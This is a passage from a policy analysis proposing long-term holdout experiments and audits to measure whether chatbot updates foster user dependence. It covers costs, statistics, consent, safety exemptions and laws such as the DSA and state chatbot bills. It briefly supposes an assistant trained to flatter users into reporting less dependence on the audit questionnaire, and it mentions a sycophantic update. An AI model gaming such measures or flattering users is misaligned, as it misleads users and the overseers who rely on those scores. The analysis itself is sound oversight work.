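2,000 × ($80 + $5.71) + 4,000 × $22.25 ≈ $260,000.

It takes far more people to find out whether a year of updates had made a break more beneficial. The design above needs 50,000, and allowing for dropouts, that would cost about $4 million.

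Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users Zhao and colleagues screened, only 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40. A company studying dependence especially wants to include the rest, so it has to offer some people much more. Suppose it offers 20,000 people random rates averaging $120 a week, or about $51 for a three-day break. If 60 percent accept, it pays out around $620,000.

| Cost to the company, 0.1% holdout for one year | Main assumption | Amount |
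|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Updates add 1% a month | $3.0 million |
| Serving the old version (S) | 64 chips, a third of them needed anyway | $1.1 million |
| Staff and engineering (E) | 15 people at $500,000 | $7.5 million |
| Surveys (P) | $2 to $50 per answer | $1.0 million |
| Paid breaks (P) | Three-day offers and the smaller two-week trial | $0.9 million |
| Total | | $13.5 million |

Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year. At that rate, it would spend $13.5 million in a little over two and a half hours. Even if staff cost three times the estimate, the total would be less than 0.06 percent of revenue. Lost revenue becomes the largest cost, ahead of staff, once the holdout exceeds about 0.25 percent of users.

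A holdout takes a larger share of a smaller company's users and revenue, because the number of people needed to detect an effect doesn't depend on the company's size. A chatbot with 12 million weekly users would have to hold out 10 percent of them to match the group sizes in this example. If it earned as much per user as OpenAI, the same $13.5 million would be 2.7 percent of its revenue.

### A cheaper substitute

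Goetz-Weiss and Cai, who work at Datadog, promote a way to avoid most of these costs. Datadog adds up the effects of the updates it shipped, using estimates from A/B tests it has already run. A plain sum would be too high because an update is more likely to pass its test if luck inflated its result, a bias called the winner's curse. Datadog's method therefore shrinks each estimate toward the average before adding them up.

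For dependence, the bias is in the opposite direction. Suppose the twelve updates that each raise dependence by 0.005 SD are tested on 100,000 users per group. If the company blocks every update with a significant increase, the updates it ships will tend to be those whose estimates were too low by chance. Those estimates will average about 0.0034 SD, so their sum will be nearly a third below the true increase.

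The same kind of correction could fix much of this, but it can't recover the later user learning and the interactions between updates that any sum of short tests misses. Goetz-Weiss and Cai themselves recommend a holdout for measuring long-term effects, and they point out that a company has to set one up before the changes begin. A company that stored January's weights could put people back on the old version later, but it couldn't recreate a group who had used nothing else all year.

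### What held-out users miss

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with a newer model and a button for harder questions. In December, it extended its dots to everyone on the Plus plan. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request. Someone held out since January would get none of these changes, and subscribers would probably notice because OpenAI advertises them.

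The loss is hard to price. Most of the people screened for the Stanford trial wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, though some may just not have wanted the bother. If the average user values ChatGPT at only $10 a week, and updates raise this value by 1 percent a month, each held-out person loses about $31 over the year. For 1.2 million people, B comes to $37 million, nearly three times the cost to the company. That is about three cents for each of the 1.2 billion users, who would all benefit from knowing whether the assistant was making them dependent.

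The company could compensate subscribers in the frozen group with a discount. It would have to give the same discount to a matching part of the current-version group, or the frozen group would have an extra reason to stay subscribed.

### Exemptions and early stopping

The design above gives everyone urgent security and safety fixes, because nobody should have to keep a version with a known dangerous fault for an experiment.

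Giving safety fixes to the frozen group can distort the comparison. Suppose eleven updates each raise dependence by 0.005 SD and a twelfth, a safety fix, lowers it by 0.02 SD. Dependence among ordinary users rises by 0.035 SD over the year. If the frozen group gets the fix too, the difference between the groups is 0.055 SD, and the company seems to have done more harm than it has. The company should therefore publish a list of the fixes it shared. It also needs to define "urgent" narrowly in advance, because a manager could otherwise call every popular update a safety fix until the two versions were nearly the same.

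A holdout should exclude children from the start. OpenAI already uses software that predicts whether a user is under 18. Excluding them doesn't bias the comparison, but the result won't apply to children, who may be more at risk than adults.

People who reach a crisis during the year are a harder case. If the newest model handles suicidal messages better, it seems wrong to leave a suicidal person on the old one. But moving these people removes some of the participants the study most needs. Suppose half of the vulnerable people in the frozen group move to the current version halfway through the year. By the end of the year, the vulnerable people in that group have had, on average, a quarter of the exposure they were meant to avoid. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect is a quarter smaller, and detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many people. The company also has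 to keep counting the people it moved as part of the frozen group, because dropping them from the analysis would make that group look healthier than it was.

A better option is to send crisis conversations in both groups to the same up-to-date model and leave everything else alone. The experiment then can't detect any effect of those conversations, but the people who have them stay in it.

Users should also be able to leave the frozen version. If 10 percent leave at the start, the company needs about 1.2 times as many people. It should offer both groups the same way out of the study, so that the offer itself doesn't create a difference between them.

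A stopping rule that waits for statistical significance would be a poor safeguard against rare harms. If a serious harm normally affects one user in 10,000 a year, or 100 people in a frozen group of a million, the company could reliably detect only increases of about 30 percent or more after a full year, and about 60 percent or more after three months. People with the power to end the experiment should therefore also review individual cases as they come in, and a single case that exposes a clear fault should be enough to trigger a fix.

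If the frozen version turns out to be more harmful, the company should move everyone off it. If the current version turns out to be more harmful, the company should withdraw or repair the update and keep the frozen group where it is, since ending the holdout would put another million people on the worse version.

Stopping the experiment early because of dependence needs a stricter threshold than stopping it because of safety. An experiment that stops at the first large difference will tend to overestimate that difference, and one that stops in June can't detect effects that don't appear until December.

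### Consent

University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval and participants' informed consent, while companies running A/B tests usually need neither. The best-known dispute over this followed a study of mood on Facebook that showed some users more positive posts and others more negative ones. The effect on the words people used was very small, but Communications of the ACM describes a fierce reaction. Critics objected to the lack of explicit consent, and some feared that the study had harmed people.

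*On the Ethics of A/B Testing* (2014), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputes the argument that everyone knows websites run tests, so anyone who uses them has agreed. Knowing that something happens doesn't make it right, and "everyone" may mean only people who follow technology. For implied consent to count, ordinary users would have to know about the particular kind of test. Few ChatGPT users are likely to expect that they might spend a year on an old version.

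A stronger defense compares the experiment with what the company would do otherwise. In a 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Michelle Meyer describes an argument she made with Christopher Chabris that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than following a hunch and imposing one version on everyone. She calls the tendency to see risk only in the experiment the "A/B illusion". *Experiments and Consent* (2019) argues more generally that if it's acceptable to do A and acceptable to do B, it's acceptable to test A against B, and that consent is necessary only for hurting people or breaking a duty to them. On this view, the notorious experiments of the past were wrong because of the harm they did.

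This fits a holdout well. Without one, all 1.2 billion users get a year of updates whose long-term effects nobody has measured. A holdout withholds those updates only from the frozen group.

*Product transparency, Corporate experiments* (2015) draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. If releasing an untested product to everyone is like an experiment, then it has the same problem of consent and disclosure, and one practice can't excuse the other. That seems right, but it is a reason to tell all users more about updates, and dropping a holdout would not bring a company closer to doing that.

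The rule in *Experiments and Consent* also works less well for long experiments. If an experiment starts in January, both versions are acceptable then, since everyone was using the old one the day before. By October, the company may know that the new model makes fewer medical errors. It would then no longer be happy to give someone the old model outside the experiment, and the case for asking permission gets stronger every month.

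Asking people to take part is feasible for a company this large. If 3 percent agree, about the share who answered Facebook's survey on ads, and the current-version group is cut to a million, the company needs to invite 80 million people. With equal numbers of answers from the two main groups, the minimum detectable effect rises to 0.025 SD. The bigger drawback is that volunteers may not be typical users, and people who know the study is about dependence may answer differently.

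A reasonable compromise would be to tell all users that long comparisons take place, let them opt out, and ask for explicit consent for anything beyond using the assistant as usual, including questionnaires and breaks. Zhao and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from Stanford's ethics board for theirs.

### When the holdout ends

At the end of the year, the frozen group loses the assistant they are used to and gets a year of updates at once, while other users had time to adjust to each one. The reaction to losing GPT-4o suggests that this will hurt some people. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Just 0.1 percent of users still used GPT-4o every day. If the same share of a frozen group of a million people cared this much about their version, that would be about 1,000 people.

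Few users would be distressed, but the company would be more directly responsible for their distress than usual, because keeping the assistant constant may have helped these users grow attached to it.

Warning people a few weeks ahead would be kind, and Anthropic has published a support page for users who have to switch models. But a warning could raise distress scores, as the approaching end of the UK trial may have done, so the company should finish December's questionnaires before it announces the change.

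The company could also let people keep the old version for longer. Doing this during the eight-week post-period would spoil the comparison, because the most attached people would be the most likely to keep it. Offering the old version afterward avoids that problem, but those people would first have to go without it for two months. The company could instead let a small, randomly chosen part of the frozen group keep the old version from the start and leave them out of the post-period. Comparing them with the people who lost it would show how much distress the switch caused and how long that distress lasted.

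## Holdouts as a tool for outside oversight

A company could run the experiment, find that its updates were making people more dependent, and keep the result to itself, though regulators and researchers would also want to know. There is already a detailed proposal for making companies publish such results, but it was written for social media feeds and needs some changes before it would work for chatbots.

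### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

*Better Feeds*, a report by a group of researchers and technology experts that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025, recommends that online platforms run holdouts continuously, for at least 12 months each. Platforms would have to publish the aggregate results and have an independent third party audit the experiments. The report deals with recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what people see in feeds, search results and streaming apps.

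The Knight-Georgetown Institute is concerned that some platforms favor whatever people are most likely to click on or share. This suits companies that sell advertising, and they reward their product teams for short-term gains in use. The European edition of the institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that publishing holdout results would change this incentive. If a platform's changes left people less satisfied than the holdout group, the public would know, so the platform would have a reason to avoid such changes.

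Holdouts work as a tool for outside oversight only if a bad result hurts the company. A headline about a chatbot making people lonelier probably would, but a list of unfamiliar metrics on a web page that few people read probably wouldn't, unless a regulator acted on it.

A legal requirement to run long-term holdouts would be a big change for most companies. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter.

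The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) puts the proposal into legal language for US states. Each year, a platform would publish its measures of long-term value to users, with results for the holdout group and everyone else. The state's attorney general would write the rules for forming holdout groups, and could exempt changes that prevent immediate harm as long as those changes don't increase engagement or revenue. That condition would make it harder for a manager to pass off a popular update as a safety fix.

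Legislators introduced the full model in the Illinois Senate and versions of it in both chambers in Minnesota, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. An Alabama bill included other parts of the proposal but not holdouts. The Minnesota Legislature lists no action on the Senate version after March 17, 2026, when another senator joined as a sponsor.

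State laws may also produce experiments that are too small. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) counts only users in Minnesota, which has roughly 4.5 million adults. If 44 percent of them use ChatGPT, as in the country as a whole, a 1 percent holdout would contain about 20,000 people. With one in ten answering a questionnaire, the minimum detectable effect would be

2.8 × √(1/2,000) ≈ 0.063 SD,

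slightly more than the whole year's increase in the twelve-update example. A state would learn more by accepting the results of a national holdout.

### How it would fit European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, places extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

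Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require such companies to assess and reduce certain risks, and Article 37 requires independent audits. The risks include harm to users' mental wellbeing, so growing dependence could plausibly count. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies should treat long holdouts as a leading tool for assessing risks, and that auditors should check how companies form the groups. But this is the institute's view of good compliance, and OpenAI could try to satisfy the Commission with other evidence.

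It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, which many conversations don't use. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not whether people come to depend on it for company.

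From January 2027, Article 40 will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study these risks. They could ask for the results of a holdout, but only if OpenAI had run one. Because a company has to set up the groups before the updates begin, guaranteeing that those results exist would take a separate requirement to run the experiment.

### What chatbot laws require

As of December 2026, no law or official proposal appears to require a chatbot company to run a long-term experiment on its users or share the results of one. There could be an obscure exception, since US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*).

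*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviews the laws that 12 states had passed by September. All require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten give minors extra protection, which generally includes reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. A company could take such measures without finding out whether young users had become less dependent.

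New York went further in October by banning 12 kinds of chatbot behavior toward minors. Popular AI (2026) reports in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that the ban covers "flattery or sycophancy" and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A regulator can check for flattery by reading the chatbot's replies, so enforcing this law doesn't require an experiment either.

California has the most detailed testing requirements. Its new law on companion chatbots and children, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. Companies must also test with children and parents whether the safety features are easy to find and use, but they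 don't have to test whether children are becoming dependent.

The California law has the same weakness as a rolling baseline. It defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Twelve small updates could each fall short of that threshold and still add up to a very different assistant.

Virginia's *SB 796* deals with dependence most directly and covers adults too. It would require companies to identify when a user is developing emotional dependence on a chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce it. The bill passed the state Senate in 2026, and legislators carried it over to 2027, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. A company could comply by flagging worrying conversations, but this wouldn't show whether its updates were causing the dependence or whether its countermeasures worked. A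 holdout could help answer the first question, and randomly varying the countermeasures could answer the second.

### Adapting the proposal to chatbots

The model bill covers software that selects and orders existing items, while a chatbot writes new replies. A version for chatbots would have to define what the company freezes, including the model, the system prompt, the features and the memory software.

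A chatbot law would also need different outcome measures. The model bill uses "long-term user value", which means outcomes that match what people say they want on reflection. This is better than retention because it can account for people who talk to a chatbot every night but say they wish they didn't. But someone who happily lets a chatbot make all her decisions would score well, so a chatbot law should require a separate measure of dependence.

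Companies should publish more than averages, because severe harm to 1 percent of users hardly changes an average. They should also report how many people score above a high cutoff, how people at risk are doing, and how uncertain each figure is.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that large holdouts are difficult for small platforms. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users could be a reasonable cutoff for chatbots too. A frozen group of one million would be 2.2 percent of the users of a service that size. If the service earned as much per user as OpenAI, the holdout would cost roughly 0.7 percent of its revenue.

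### Why a company's own result may not be enough

Even with these changes, a company that controlled the details could follow the law and tell outsiders very little. It could start by measuring many things and publishing the most flattering. If a year of updates has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will show a significant improvement is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

Registration in advance prevents this. Before the experiment starts, the company files a public plan that lists the outcomes, group sizes, analysis method and end date. But the company could still register outcomes it expects to look good, such as retention. The model bill lets the platform choose the main outcomes, but an auditor or regulator should choose them instead. The auditor might choose badly, since psychologists don't agree on how to measure dependence, but using the same questionnaire for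 every company would at least make their results comparable.

A company could also make the experiment too small to detect a real change. With only 500 answers from its holdout group, it would miss an increase of 0.06 SD about three times in four, and could then truthfully report no significant difference. The rules should cap the minimum detectable effect. This is more useful than requiring a minimum number of accounts, because many people won't answer.

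The choice of baseline matters just as much. A holdout that began just after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025 would have used the earlier version, GG, as its baseline. GG was also too sycophantic, so OpenAI's later versions might have looked harmless or even beneficial by comparison. A regulator could prevent a company from choosing a convenient start date by drawing the date at random and announcing it on the day. The version in use that day might still foster dependence, so the company should also test a version designed to discourage dependence.

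If the company can stop the experiment whenever it likes, it may stop when the results look good. A registered end date and a minimum of 12 months would prevent that. They wouldn't reveal effects that take several years to appear, so the auditor should be able to extend the experiment if the difference between the groups is still growing.

The company may withhold bad results. A public register of experiments makes a missing result obvious, and a law can require publication. Voluntary cooperation with academics is a weaker solution because, as Tech Policy Press' *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership* argues, when platforms choose who studies them, people will wonder which questions the researchers weren't allowed to ask. But compulsory publication may make companies more reluctant to run other experiments. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media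 feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), fear of lawsuits and lost revenue already limits what platforms are willing to test.

A harder problem is that a company may train its assistant to improve the published score. For example, an assistant could keep telling people how independent they are, so that they report less dependence without needing it any less. Suppose that each month the company releases whichever of five candidate updates lowers the score most. Suppose also that the candidates' effects on the score and on real dependence both vary by 0.01 SD, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. After a year, the score will have fallen by

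12 × 1.16 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14 SD,

but real dependence will have fallen by only 0.07 SD. Users would still be better off, though only half as much as the company's report suggested. If the correlation dropped to zero because the company had trained directly on the questionnaire, users wouldn't be better off at all.

The auditor could keep some questions secret and change them each year, but secrecy is hard to maintain because some users will paste the questions into the chatbot. The auditor could also use measures that are harder to manipulate, such as how people cope when they are paid to take a break from the assistant.

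Auditors need some independence too. They could assign users to groups themselves and send test prompts to the frozen version throughout the year to check that it hasn't changed. California's law forbids a company from tying an auditor's pay to the findings, but the company still hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

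Outside researchers could check the company's analysis by working with the data on a secure system, with names removed. They might notice harm to a small group that does not show up in the company's averages. But they could study only what the company recorded.

### Faster and cheaper methods

Regulators could avoid many of these problems by using methods that don't rely on the company. The costs in this table assume one cent to produce or score each reply or conversation, and $100 to recruit and pay each participant in an outside trial.

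| Method | Time needed | Approximate cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Hours | $100 for 10,000 replies | How the assistant's behavior has changed |
| Monitoring conversations | Days or weeks | $10,000 per million conversations | How people and the assistant behave together |
| Outside trial | Months | $1 million for 10,000 people, plus staff | How a particular behavior affects volunteers |
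| Company holdout | Three months to several years | About $14 million a year | How the company's updates affect its users |

Anyone with access to a chatbot can send every new version the same prompts and score the replies. The 100-model comparison by Kirk and colleagues showed that this method can reveal a gradual rise in friendliness across the industry. It would also have been a much better way than a holdout to catch the April 2025 update, because the flattery was obvious in the replies.

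A holdout would still be useful if a regulator required companies to stop their assistants from becoming more flattering or clingy, because testing an assistant with fixed prompts doesn't measure its effect on people. The UK trial suggests that a friendlier version can leave people either more or less attached, depending on how friendly the assistant already was.

A friendliness score also misses dependence that comes from an assistant's usefulness. A regulator should act on a clear increase in flattery without waiting a year, but a steady score doesn't show that users are fine. The two methods work well together, because testing with prompts can help identify which update caused a change found in a holdout.

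Monitoring real conversations covers the users as well as the chatbot, but it is hard to separate the effects of updates from changes in what people ask, as with the ChatGPT and Claude conversations described earlier. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's figures or on conversations that volunteers donate.

### Six months without the platforms' permission

An outside trial can identify causes because the researchers randomly assign what each participant gets. Such trials used to be hard to arrange. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani wrote in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (2024) that only platform employees and the occasional academic partner could run experiments on a platform. Researchers have since worked around this limit by changing what people see in their own web browsers.

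The largest such experiment is described in detail by its organizers.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of reordering social media feeds on 9,386 Americans for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension. Whenever Facebook, Reddit or X loaded a feed, the extension sent the first 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the participant saw them. A control group of 2,729 people installed the same extension but saw their normal feeds.

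The new feeds reduced hostility toward the other political party by about 0.03 SD. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on only three. One of those effects was that people's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, and a company choosing which results to highlight might have left that out.

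The trial by Stray and colleagues lasted much longer than most outside experiments, such as a two-month trial of feeds on the social network Bluesky (Northwestern University, 2026). Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured settled effects, because earlier work suggests that users take about three months to respond to changes. That may be optimistic, since Pandora's listeners took more than a year.

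Keeping people involved was difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Responses fell from 16,823 on the first survey to 3,739 on the last. The researchers found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed, but dropout would be a greater concern in a trial of dependence, because dependence may itself affect who leaves.

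With 3,739 final answers, a simple comparison between the control group and everyone else would have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.10 SD. The researchers could detect a smaller effect because they measured how each person's answers changed and because political feelings are probably fairly stable. Dependence scores may vary more from month to month, so a chatbot trial might need more people.

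A similar extension could remove compliments and offers to continue the conversation from a chatbot's replies before users saw them. The original extension worked only on desktop computers, however, so people would still get the normal chatbot on their phones. Researchers could also give volunteers their own app, as Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks.

Outsiders also can't keep people on last January's ChatGPT unless OpenAI continues to offer it. Their trials could show that flattery makes people more dependent, but not that a year of OpenAI's updates has done so. Regulators need the company's cooperation to find out whether it has, which is the best argument for requiring that cooperation by law.

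### Getting results sooner

A company that updates its chat model every five weeks will have made about ten updates before a one-year holdout ends. The result will come too late to stop any of them, but it will still be useful because the company will probably choose the next ten in much the same way.

The auditor can also check the results every quarter and alert the regulator if they cross a threshold that the company registered in advance. If each monthly update adds 0.005 SD to dependence, the design described earlier would probably detect the increase after six months. The company might then fix the problem, which would shrink the difference by December. The company should therefore publish the interim results along with the final ones, because the final results alone would make the year look better than it was.

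Overlapping groups would provide full-year results more often. The company could freeze a new group every quarter and keep each one for 12 months. After the first year, four groups would always be running, and a full-year result would arrive every three months.

This needn't require more users. If the company divided its million frozen users into four groups of 250,000, each would provide about 6,250 answers a quarter, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.019 to about 0.036 SD. That is still small enough to detect a yearly increase of 0.06 SD, but not the 0.028 SD that might come from selecting updates for retention. Four groups of a million would keep the original precision, but lost revenue would rise from $2.5 million to about $10 million a year. Either way, engineers would have to maintain four old versions at once.

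The company could keep a small part of each group frozen for another two years to look for slower effects. If it froze its first group in January 2027, it would have four full-year results before California's first child safety audits are due in 2029.
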